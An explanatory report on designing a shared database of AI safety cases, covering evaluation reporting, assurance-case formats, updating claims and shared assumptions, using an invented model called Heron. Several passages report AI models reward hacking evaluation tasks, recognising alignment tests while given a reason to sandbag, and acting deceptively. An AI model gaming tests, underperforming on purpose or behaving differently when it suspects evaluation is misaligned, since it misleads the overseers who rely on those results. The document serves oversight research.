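Small differences in method can hide real differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to show the improvement. A database that stored only the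 test's name and OpenAI's scores would have listed the two models as equals.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what evaluators should report. For a database, the list translates into six entries for each evidence item:

- the kind of claim that the test is meant to support;
- the tasks, in enough detail to show what skills they need;
- the system tested, including its tools, its safeguards and its harness, which is the software that lets the model use tools, remember earlier steps and retry;
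- the budget, in attempts, time, money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes);
- the elicitation methods, meaning what the evaluators did to draw out the model's abilities;
- the checks for anything that could distort the result.

OpenAI gives figures for several of these. When AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the record should label it as one. The $40 limit in Heron's tests matters for the same reason.

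Checks can change a result just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A database should store both numbers and the reason for the difference, because another evaluator might disagree about which successes to count.

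In another case, Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of the samples, found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized it was being tested for alignment. The good score is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

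The first entry in the list, the kind of claim, makes records hard to compare, because a test designed for one kind of claim may be poor evidence for another. To show that Heron can't do something, its developer should use the harness, tools and prompts that suit Heron best. To compare Heron with Plover, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or the same small set of harnesses, for both. A shared harness might understate Heron's abilities, while tuning a harness to each model makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the models or the tuning.

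Each record should contain two results, one from the strongest setup the developer can find and one from a common setup. OpenAI already does something similar for its own models by asking capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through its Codex software. For a shared database, developers would have to agree on a common harness and tasks. OpenAI has helped to found the Appia Foundation. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, published by OpenAI, says the foundation will write open specifications for assessing AI systems, partly so that organisations can reuse each other's evidence.

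*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed checklist, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison and the interpretation. A developer gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting the whole criterion.

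Under one criterion, the developer must at minimum state whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must also give the scores that would count as evidence, justify them briefly and state whether it chose them before or after the test. Readers would want to know if Heron's developer had picked the apprentices' average as its threshold only after seeing Heron's score. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can get credit by showing it to an independent body that vouches for it.

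Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were among the most detailed available. At least one of the three met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, in part or in full, but the best-reported single test, in the o3 report, met only 11 of the 20 that applied to it. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

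The companies often left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but not the scores of human experts, while the other two companies did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's six results, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and possibly level with them on the rest. The original report showed only that Gemini did better than earlier Gemini models. Required fields would fill gaps like these with little effort, since the information is often already in the paper that introduced the test.

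STREAM has limits as a model for the evidence field. It does not cover human uplift studies, red-teaming or cybersecurity, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It measures only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a bad test could score full marks. Grading also takes judgement. Reed and colleagues had two analysts grade most of the tests separately, then met to settle the differences and voted in a few cases. Software could check that every entry in a database is filled in, but people would have to check that the entries are informative.

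### A form that computers can read

A drawing of Heron's argument would be enough for someone reading that one case. To search hundreds of cases, a program needs the graph as data. That means a list of nodes, which are the claims and pieces of evidence, and a list of links, each with a type that shows how one node bears on another. Here is a short, simplified extract from Heron's invented record:

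```yaml
record: heron-cyber
version: 2
nodes:
  - id: C1
    kind: claim
    text: "Heron is worse than an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities"
    state: needsSupport
  - id: E1
    kind: evidence
    text: "Heron solved 6 of 40 discovery tasks"
    file: discovery-report-3
    budget: "$40 per attempt"
  - id: D1
    kind: claim
    text: "Each attempt stopped at $40, and the attacker has $1,000"
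    state: asserted
links:
  - {type: evidence, from: E1, to: C1}
  - {type: inference, from: D1, to: C1, counter: true}
```

The first link runs from the test result to the claim it supports. The second runs from the defeater to the same claim, and "counter: true" marks it as an objection. Because nobody has answered the objection, the claim's state is "needsSupport". A program could read thousands of such files and list every claim that has no evidence, or every test with a budget below $100, but it could not determine whether the forty tasks were a fair sample of real attacks.

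Engineers already have a much fuller format of this kind. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, from the software standards consortium Object Management Group, defines which nodes and links a file may contain. Assurance cases include safety cases, as well as cases about other properties such as security. The first version of SACM came out in 2013, the current formal version (2.3) in October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026.

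In SACM, the author of a case links a source to a target and can attach a description of the reasoning. A link from claim A to claim B, as the Object Management Group defines it, means that the truth of A implies the truth of B. Other links attach evidence or context, and the author can mark a link as a counter-argument. A claim can also have further claims about it, such as how confident the author is. Each claim has one of six states, which the Object Management Group defines roughly as follows:

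- *asserted*: the author puts the claim forward (this is the default);
- *needsSupport*: the author has yet to supply further argument or evidence;
- *assumed*: the author takes the claim to be true without supporting it;
- *axiomatic*: the claim is true by its nature and needs no support;
- *defeated*: counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim;
- *asCited*: the claim refers to another claim and takes its state from there.

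These states cover most of what Heron's record needs. The template's assumption that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel would count as axiomatic, since the two are opposites. The assumption that under-elicitation has only two important causes, poor effort by the evaluators and sandbagging by the model, would count as assumed, because somebody might think of a third. None of the states covers a risk that the developer knows about and has accepted, so the database would have to add one.

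SACM could let developers keep their preferred notation. The Object Management Group's specification requires conforming software to import and export cases in a common file format, and there are published mappings to SACM from both GSN and CAE. Heron's developer could use GSN, Plover's could use CAE, and the database could store both cases as SACM files.

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains what a SACM file adds to a diagram. GSN and CAE diagrams describe evidence in ordinary language and have no built-in way to link the description to the actual document. SACM has one, so a reader could go from "six of forty" to the right version of the test report. Authors can also define a shared vocabulary, which would settle what "argument" means before anyone fills in the field. A developer can also show outsiders chosen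 parts of a case and keep the rest private.

Wei and Kelly's group were the standard's principal contributors, but they were frank about its problems. Many of the tools did not store cases as structured data. Those that did each used their own version of GSN, and the ones that claimed to support SACM supported a version that the Object Management Group had replaced in 2018. Two tools could therefore export the same case differently. The tools may have improved since 2019, but the operator of a database should test this before promising developers that any SACM file will work.

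### Labels for claims, arguments and evidence

A reader might want to find every safety case that relies on expert opinion, or every claim that one model is as safe as another. Developers would have to label the nodes consistently to make such searches possible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a set of labels that Lee, Zhu and colleagues developed from a review of 112 studies.

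They divide claims into three types. In an assertion-based claim, the developer states that a system is safe, either outright or compared with something else, such as the previous version. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as text-only use by authorised staff. A capability-limited claim depends on something the system cannot or will not do.

The paper's abstract lists five types of argument. Demonstrative arguments point to layers of protection, and comparative arguments point to a baseline. Risk-based arguments use an estimate of risk or a risk-management framework. Causal arguments explain why a failure happened and why the repair works, and normative arguments cite compliance with a standard. The body of the paper adds a sixth type, capability-oriented arguments, in which the system is safe because of its own limits or the controls on it.

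The seven families of evidence are tests and user studies (empirical), benchmarks against people or other systems (comparative), calculations of risk (model-based), expert judgement, mathematical proof (formal), records from real use (operational) and studies of a model's internal workings (mechanistic).

The paper also combines these labels into reusable patterns. In the pattern for systems whose abilities emerge only in testing, the top claim is that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. The developer supports this claim with a demonstrative argument that the controls work, a causal argument that it has explained and fixed each hazard found so far, and a risk-based argument from tests run after the fixes. Heron's developer could use this pattern for a later version that needs safeguards.

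The cyber inability template is a useful test of the labels, because its structure is so explicit. They fit some parts much better than others:

| Part of the cyber template | Closest label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "No unacceptable cyber risk" | Assertion-based claim | Clear |
| "Heron cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level" | Capability-limited claim | Overlaps with assertion-based, because it compares the non-expert with an apprentice |
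| The split into conventional and novel attacks | Demonstrative argument | Poor: the split is between threats, not layers of protection |
| The step from low scores to a lack of ability | Capability-oriented argument | Overlaps with comparative and risk-based, because it uses a human baseline as a threshold |
| Heron's scores on the two sets of tasks | Empirical evidence | Clear |
| The apprentices' averages | Comparative evidence | Overlaps with empirical |
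| Experts' opinion that the tasks are realistic | Expert judgement | Clear |
| The emergency procedure | Operational evidence | Fair: it is a plan, and nobody may have used it yet |

The evidence labels work best, probably because they describe what somebody did to get the evidence. The argument labels overlap more. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* treats overlap as legitimate and lists two kinds of argument under two headings each. A database could allow several labels on one node, but searches would then be less precise.

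The capability-limited type includes both models that lack an ability and models that have learned to refuse to use it. Goemans and colleagues define inability more strictly, as what a system cannot do even without any safeguards. A jailbreak can get past a refusal, but it can't give a model a skill it never had. Someone who searched the database for capability-limited claims would find both kinds of model under one label and could be misled about their safety.

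One extra entry would distinguish a model that can't hack from one that can but usually declines. It would record whether the safety claim still holds when the developer removes the refusal training and the filters. Heron's developer tested a version without either, so it could answer yes for the tests it has run. The developer of a model that only declines would have to answer no.

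## Updating records and tracing shared assumptions

Heron's record describes version 1.3 as the developer tested it. A month later the developer may release version 1.4, or let version 1.3 run code. Attackers may find a better way to prompt Heron, or a water company may start using it to help run its pumps. Any of these changes could make the safety case wrong even though its text stays the same.

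AI developers keep retraining their models and adding tools, whereas aircraft makers freeze their software after certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not hear that the model has changed.

Inability arguments can expire especially quickly, because developers want their models to become more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so Google DeepMind would be working to build some of the abilities its argument relied on the model not having. It also says a safety case should state how long it is valid, justify that period, and explain what observed behaviour would end it. Heron's record might state that it expires after six months, or as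 soon as anyone gets Heron to solve twelve of the forty discovery tasks.

When a developer replaces a record, the database should keep the old version and the reason for the change. Some developers already do part of this. In July 2025 OpenAI repaired SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, and updated the results in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, with a dated note. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists both the old and the new figures. One score on BrowseComp, a web-browsing test, fell from 83.97% to 83.73% because Anthropic had found three more answers that the model reached by unintended routes. But anyone who had quoted the old score would learn of the correction only by chance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a registry of validated safety cases in which oversight bodies could trace such changes.

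They also suggest that a developer can argue an updated system is still safe by showing, among other things, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests. But if the developer compares each version only with the one before, small increases in risk can add up. Ten updates that each add two percentage points to a model's hacking score could all pass, although the total rise is twenty points. The record should therefore also compare the new version with the one in the developer's original safety argument.

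### From a monitored indicator to a flagged claim

In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which people and software would revise together as the system changed. According to Lee, Zhu and colleagues, the proposal links claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators, and Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for cyber risk. The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. Each has a threshold, and the claim it is attached to has failed if the measurement crosses that threshold.

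For Heron, the process might go like this (the figures are invented):

1. The developer attaches an indicator to the claim that Heron is worse than an apprentice at finding vulnerabilities. Apprentices solve 45% of the discovery tasks on average, so the developer sets the threshold at 30% to leave a margin.
2. Every week a program reruns the forty tasks, using the newest tools and prompts that attackers are known to have.
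3. For ten weeks Heron solves between five and eight tasks, and the claim keeps its support.
4. In the eleventh week, with a new tool, Heron solves fourteen, or 35%.
5. The program changes the claim's state to "needsSupport", follows the links upwards and does the same to every claim that depends on it, including the top one.
6. Staff receive the list of flagged claims and decide whether to block the tool, write a new argument or withdraw Heron.

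OpenAI's plan to pause training runs when something invalidates a safety case would start at the last step. The weekly test is a leading indicator because it can give a warning before anyone is harmed, while the number of break-ins traced to Heron's users would be a lagging indicator.

A flag is either on or off, so it can't show that a hundred good weeks are better evidence than ten. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, replace it with three numbers that add up to one. If an indicator has held *r* times and failed *s* times, then

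*belief = r / (r + s + 2)*

*disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)*

*uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)*

After ten good weeks, belief in Heron's indicator is 0.83 and uncertainty is 0.17. After a hundred, they are 0.98 and 0.02. But with simple counting, one failure after ten good weeks lowers belief only to 0.77, even though Heron may have just become dangerous. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief when an indicator fails. They accept that this departs from standard Bayesian updating.

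Herd and colleagues demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In earlier tests the software had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. They then added uncertainty by hand because they could not be sure of the test data's quality. During the simulated drives, a monitor calculated the share of nearby cones that the software missed in each frame. The method assumes that successive batches of data are independent. That may be reasonable for traffic cones, but it is less reasonable for attacks, because attackers learn from their failures and tell each other what works.

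Developers also need to work out the effects of planned changes. Engineers traditionally did this by hand, according to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014). *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that takes the old system, the new system and a map of how the safety case relates to them. The algorithm marks each part of the case for revision, rechecking or reuse.

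Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a prototype for a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. One claim in the vehicle's safety case is that a false alarm is harmless, because whatever is behind the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop in time. Cheng and colleagues wrote this as a formula and gave it tags such as "braking distance". If a factory changes the vehicle's speed, an engineer can use the tag to find the formula and check whether it still holds. The prototype shows failed evidence in red. If no evidence fails, the engineer only updates the stored figures. If some fails, the engineer may be able to restore it by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to rewrite it.

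Work since 2024 has mostly continued in this practical direction. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, covers systems in which monitoring after release triggers updates to the safety evidence. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically recertify a system that keeps changing. A chatbot would probably be harder to recertify this way than a factory vehicle, since nobody has a formula for how much a chatbot helps a novice hacker. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that manual updating may not work either, because AI agents can change their own code, prompts and tools faster than people can revise the safety case.

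### Finding every record that relies on a flawed test

Separate documents can each have an indicator and a version history, and a database adds links between them. Suppose the forty discovery tasks used to test Heron and Plover come from a public test called Lockbox. A researcher discovers that the copy for AI models lacks a file, so no model could have solved half of the tasks. The apprentices had a complete copy. Counting only the twenty solvable tasks, Heron's score rises from six out of forty to 30%, and Plover's from eight out of forty to 40%. With only twenty tasks, neither score is clearly below the apprentices' 45%.

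The database holds eight records from four developers, whose models are Heron, Plover, Dunlin and Avocet. (All of this is invented.) A program searches for everything that depends on Lockbox:

| Record | How it uses Lockbox | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, public release | As the only evidence that Heron is poor at finding vulnerabilities | Claim unsupported |
| Heron, internal use | Never mentions Lockbox, but cites the public record for the same claim | Claim unsupported |
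| Plover, public release | Together with a trial of volunteers | Recheck whether the trial is enough by itself |
| Plover, internal use | Not at all; the argument relies on containment | Not listed |
| Dunlin, public release | As the only evidence that Dunlin is poor at finding vulnerabilities | Claim unsupported |
| Dunlin, internal use | Takes only the apprentices' average, as a threshold for another test | Listed, but the evidence stands |
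| Avocet, public release | Not at all; the developer assumes Avocet can hack and relies on safeguards | Not listed |
| Avocet, internal use | To decide how closely to monitor Avocet | Recheck the level of monitoring |

The program lists six records, and a person then decides how serious the problem is for each. The record for Heron's internal use does not contain the word "Lockbox", so an ordinary word search would have missed it. The program finds it by following the links from the test to the claim and from the claim to the second record. GSN-IA similarly has one routine for direct dependencies within a safety case and another that follows the whole chain.

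The search can only find links that somebody has entered. If Dunlin's developer calls the test "LB-40", or leaves out the version number, the search may miss it. A claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. Heron may still be a worse hacker than an apprentice, but its developer no longer has the evidence to show it.

### SWE-bench Verified

Something similar happened with a real test, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 to replace an earlier set that marked some correct answers as wrong, and three experts checked each problem. In spring 2025, it was one of five evaluations that OpenAI used to judge whether o3 and o4-mini had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A version of o3 without refusal training solved 71% of the problems. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the set had fixed faults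 such as incorrect grading. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its evaluations for the threshold on autonomous AI research.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two serious faults in the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set. Some of the tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of a task and its official solution when given only the problem's identifier.

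The first fault makes a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous in an inability argument, and the second makes it look more capable. The true score could therefore be above or below the published one, and nobody can correct it with simple arithmetic. OpenAI's conclusion about o3 and o4-mini probably still holds, because it depended mainly on their poor results on more open-ended tasks. On PaperBench, for example, where models have to replicate published AI research, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%. A record with the links filled in would have made this easy to see.

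OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that test as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. OpenAI also acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. A developer who had followed its advice would have had to revise the same claim twice.

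Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Readers of the old system cards will not see that label unless they look up the test. In a database, the operator could attach the label to the test once, and it would appear in every record that cites the test.

### How doubts add up

A flagged claim may matter a great deal to the conclusion or hardly at all, and some safety engineers try to calculate how much. Suppose the top claim in a safety case is true only if five premises are all true, and the developer is 97% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false cannot be more than the five separate chances added together:

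*confidence ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.85*

The developer can therefore be at least 85% sure of the conclusion, however the premises are related. If they are independent, the developer can multiply:

*confidence = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86*

If a flawed test then reduces confidence in one premise to 60%, the guaranteed figure falls to 48% and the figure for independent premises falls to about 53%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both calculations to a piece of the cyber inability template. It uses Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, in which reviewers check an argument's logic before they put numbers on it. The piece claims that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring detects every such attack within a day, staff revise the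 safety case within five days, and the company switches the model off within one more day. Four further assumptions connect the evidence to these claims and the claims to the conclusion, for seven parts in all.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the three claims 60%, 90% and 80% likely. Multiplication then gave about 20% for the conclusion, and adding up the doubts gave no guaranteed confidence. They also calculated that to be 95% sure of the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven parts. A complete safety case has many more parts, so the developer would need to be even surer of each one.

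Somebody has to supply the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of everyone's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison, meaning that its percentages were closer to how often things happened. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. It estimated a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a developer from shutting its model down. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which shows that the panel is consistent but not that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model are likely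 to share its mistakes.

One objection is that all such figures are guesses. No company could learn from experience that it is 99.3% likely to switch off a profitable model within a day. Even showing that a shutdown procedure works that often would take about 430 successful drills in a row, and drills would not involve giving up the model's revenue. Multiplying the figures also puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, because every extra premise they write down lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments for this, but these require more judgement. They recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

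Barrett and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that rough numbers can still show developers which doubts to investigate first. In their example, raising the weakest claim from 60% to 90% would increase the total by half, while raising the strongest from 90% to 99% would increase it by a tenth. The weakest claim would remain the better place to start even if all the estimates were fairly inaccurate. Two of the people who reviewed Google DeepMind's scheming case similarly found that trying to weigh the evidence formally made them examine it more carefully, but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

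That seems a good reason for a database to store the estimates, along with who made them and how, but not to rank records by them. A developer with five vague premises could easily score higher than one with twenty precise ones.

### Doubts that several records share

Suppose Heron and Plover each have a 1% chance of failing dangerously. The chance that both fail is

*P(both fail) = P(Heron fails) × P(Plover fails, given that Heron fails)*

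If the failures are independent, the chance that both systems fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if all the doubt about both systems comes from one assumption, such as "our tests would detect a model that underperforms on purpose", then both fail whenever it is false, and the chance rises to 1%, a hundred times higher. If only half of each system's risk comes from the shared assumption, the chance is still about 0.5%.

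Engineers call this common-cause failure. With eight systems, each with a 1% chance of failure, the average number of failures is 0.08 whether or not they share a cause. But if they do, all eight may fail at once, leaving customers with no safer model to switch to and every developer needing the same experts. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified had a common cause. The benchmark draws its problems from public code that many developers train on, and OpenAI found signs of leaked answers in its own models as well as Anthropic's and Google's.

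A shared cause has the opposite effect on the premises inside one argument. If the five premises at 97% were always true or false together, confidence in the conclusion would be 97% instead of 86%. The danger is treating systems or safeguards as backups for each other when they depend on the same thing. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown in the seven-day shutdown plan might all rely on the same team and budget.

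Someone reading a single safety case can't see how many others make the same assumption. If each assumption had its own identifier, the database could count the records that depend on it, and researchers could study the most common assumptions first. Developers would have to use the same identifier for the same assumption, which takes more agreement than filling in the same fields.

The database could also show where a different kind of test would help most. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that Heron is safe after one test, and a safe model would pass a second test 95% of the time. If the second test resembles the first, a dangerous model that passed the first might pass the second 92% of the time, and a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence only to 71%. If the second test works very differently, such a model might pass it only 12% of the time, and a pass would raise the reviewer's confidence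 to 95%.

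## The case for a public database shared by all developers

Supporters of a public database want everyone to be able to read enough safety cases to count how many share an assumption. AISI made the basic case for openness when it announced its safety case work in August 2024. Researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and which safety methods work, and AISI argued that "publicly discussing potential safety cases allows us to scrutinise and improve them". It wanted its sketches to be open to companies, academics and civil society where possible.

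AISI also wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if that meant guessing. Someone who sketches a safety case for a contained model, for example, has to decide where the model works, what contains it and whether the red team can improve its jailbreaks over several tries. A critic can then object to each of those choices. AISI acknowledged that a sketch with guessed details applies to fewer systems than a template does. Two benefits of publishing therefore conflict, because outsiders find errors most easily in a specific argument and developers can most easily reuse a general one. AISI expected to need both sketches and templates, and a database probably would too.

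### What came of AISI's hub

As a hub, AISI planned to write sketches itself, run forums and advise other sketch writers, and informally red-team the results. By August 2024 it had started collaborating with two frontier AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo and Redwood Research. If a collaboration was too sensitive to publish in full, AISI hoped to release parts of it.

The writing produced the most visible results. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presented the cyber template as usable by developers for some systems that already existed. The misuse case came with an interactive version of its uplift model, so anyone who doubts the assumed number of attackers can enter a different one. The forums and informal red-teaming seem to have produced much less public material.

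By May 2025, AISI's alignment team had another use for the sketches. It planned to break proposals for aligning AI into safety case sketches, look for gaps, and fund outside specialists to fill them. One gap in the debate sketch is how to find the rare inputs that make a model behave badly. Once AISI had described this as a separate problem, some researchers could work on it while others developed debate, assuming it would be solved. A reader commented under the post that debate would probably not work out, but that the smaller problems would be useful anyway. This is a good argument for openness, since someone who rejected the main idea could still use the parts.

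The work may have slowed since then. In a June 2026 list of AISI's publications, only one entry is labelled "Safety Cases", and it dates from June 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because AISI's work on safeguards and alignment also produced safety cases. AISI has continued to share its tools, and in June 2026 it open-sourced parts of its evaluation software. But the hub became a set of examples and a research programme, and developers do not file their own safety cases there.

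Other researchers have reused the public examples. Feakins and colleagues note that later work at AISI builds directly on an early framework by Clymer and others, and Cârlan's and Barrett's groups built on the cyber template. Developers have reused them less. None of the inventory's documents about real models is a completed copy of the cyber template.

### Who would save work

In February 2025, Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful for decisions inside a company, but could imagine developers later publishing them in some form, the way they publish model cards. In one of their examples, someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and the company's incident team checks the safety case to see whether existing safeguards cover it. If the case were public, other companies' teams could check it too. Plover's developer might find that Heron's developer had investigated the same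 jailbreak a month earlier and written down what worked.

A small company could save more. Suppose Wren, an imaginary firm with twelve employees, adapts an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to help water engineers. Wren could copy Heron's list of attackers and check which of Heron's seven defeaters also apply to its own product. If Wren used the same hacking tasks, it could reuse the apprentices' average scores instead of paying skilled people to attempt seventy tasks. It would still have to test its own model, which might behave differently after being adapted. Nobody knows how much money this would save. The Appia Foundation hopes for similar savings from reused evidence.

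Engineers in older industries can share argument patterns through SCSC's repository, though there is little published evidence of how often anyone reuses one. But if Wren copies an argument from Heron that contains a mistake, Wren also copies the mistake and may have fewer people able to notice it. A database that recorded the copying could notify Wren when somebody found the flaw.

### A questionnaire that developers answer in public

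Developers have already accepted one common set of public questions. The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 to agree on principles for advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, hosts reports in which companies describe their practices. One stated purpose of these reports is to make companies' measures against risk comparable.

The questions on risk in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) concern the organisation as a whole, and so do most of OpenAI's answers. The questions include how the organisation classifies risks, how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and whether it uses outside experts. Asked whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations', to identify risks, OpenAI answered only "yes". Asked how tests lead to action, it wrote that problems found by red-teamers often lead to changes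 such as retraining or new safeguards in the product, but gave no example.

One of the more specific answers is that OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers before launching GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The answer gives some idea of the effort, but it omits what the red-teamers found and why OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable. The developers of Heron and Plover could give the same answers to all of these questions even if only one of the models was good at hacking.

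The reports are a precedent, and they suggest that companies will publicly answer the same questions when the answers commit them to little. The OECD's site now advertises a pilot of version 2.0 of the framework. Such a scheme would be much closer to a database of safety cases if each company answered one extra question about why it considers its most capable released model safe enough and what evidence would change its mind.

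### What happened to shared incident data

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes and nobody kept a common record of them. The public database has been useful. The Guardian relied on its analysis to report on deepfake fraud, for example, and the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents builds partly on its work. But McGregor also hoped for a network of companies and governments that would collect and share records of incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

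McGregor attributes the companies' absence to liability. A company that keeps frank written accounts of the harm its products do may have to hand them to the people suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while the plaintiffs in about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Many companies do collect related material, such as complaints and bug reports, without calling it a record of harm.

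Governments have long coordinated reports of security flaws, and people broadly accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Collecting reports of harm is politically harder because it could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and establish a path to federal reporting. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and expand from there.

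Like an incident report, a published safety case could be used against its developer in court, even though it argues that the product is safe. The fields that help outsiders most are the ones a plaintiff's lawyer would read first. If an attacker with a bigger budget than Heron's testers later used Heron to break into a water company, the open defeater about the $40 limit would show that the developer knew about the gap. A cautious legal department might tell the engineers not to write down such doubts. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would not add anything to a public database. Supporters of the database may therefore need a law that protects honestly recorded doubts, much as aviation's reporting systems depend on people not being punished for a first mistake.

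Outsiders can also collect some of this information without the companies' help. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, gathered from public posts and sorted by an AI classifier, which rated 121 of the incidents as severe. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they are users' unverified accounts and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. They could still alert a reviewer to a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a safety case's argument.

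Licensing would also be an obstacle for a safety case database. The project leaves the AI Incident Database's records out of its published collection because they have a share-alike licence, which requires anyone who adapts the material to release it on the same terms. To avoid a similar problem, the operator of a safety case database should settle the licence before anyone files a case.

Some developers voluntarily disclose problems with their models. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the six incidents in September, when it also announced a framework for reporting misalignment.

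### The same test on twenty models

Most public data on AI safety comes from developers' own tests, as Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) points out. On 1 December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lets readers compare models that a single outside organisation has tested. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. In the reward hacking benchmark, Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat.

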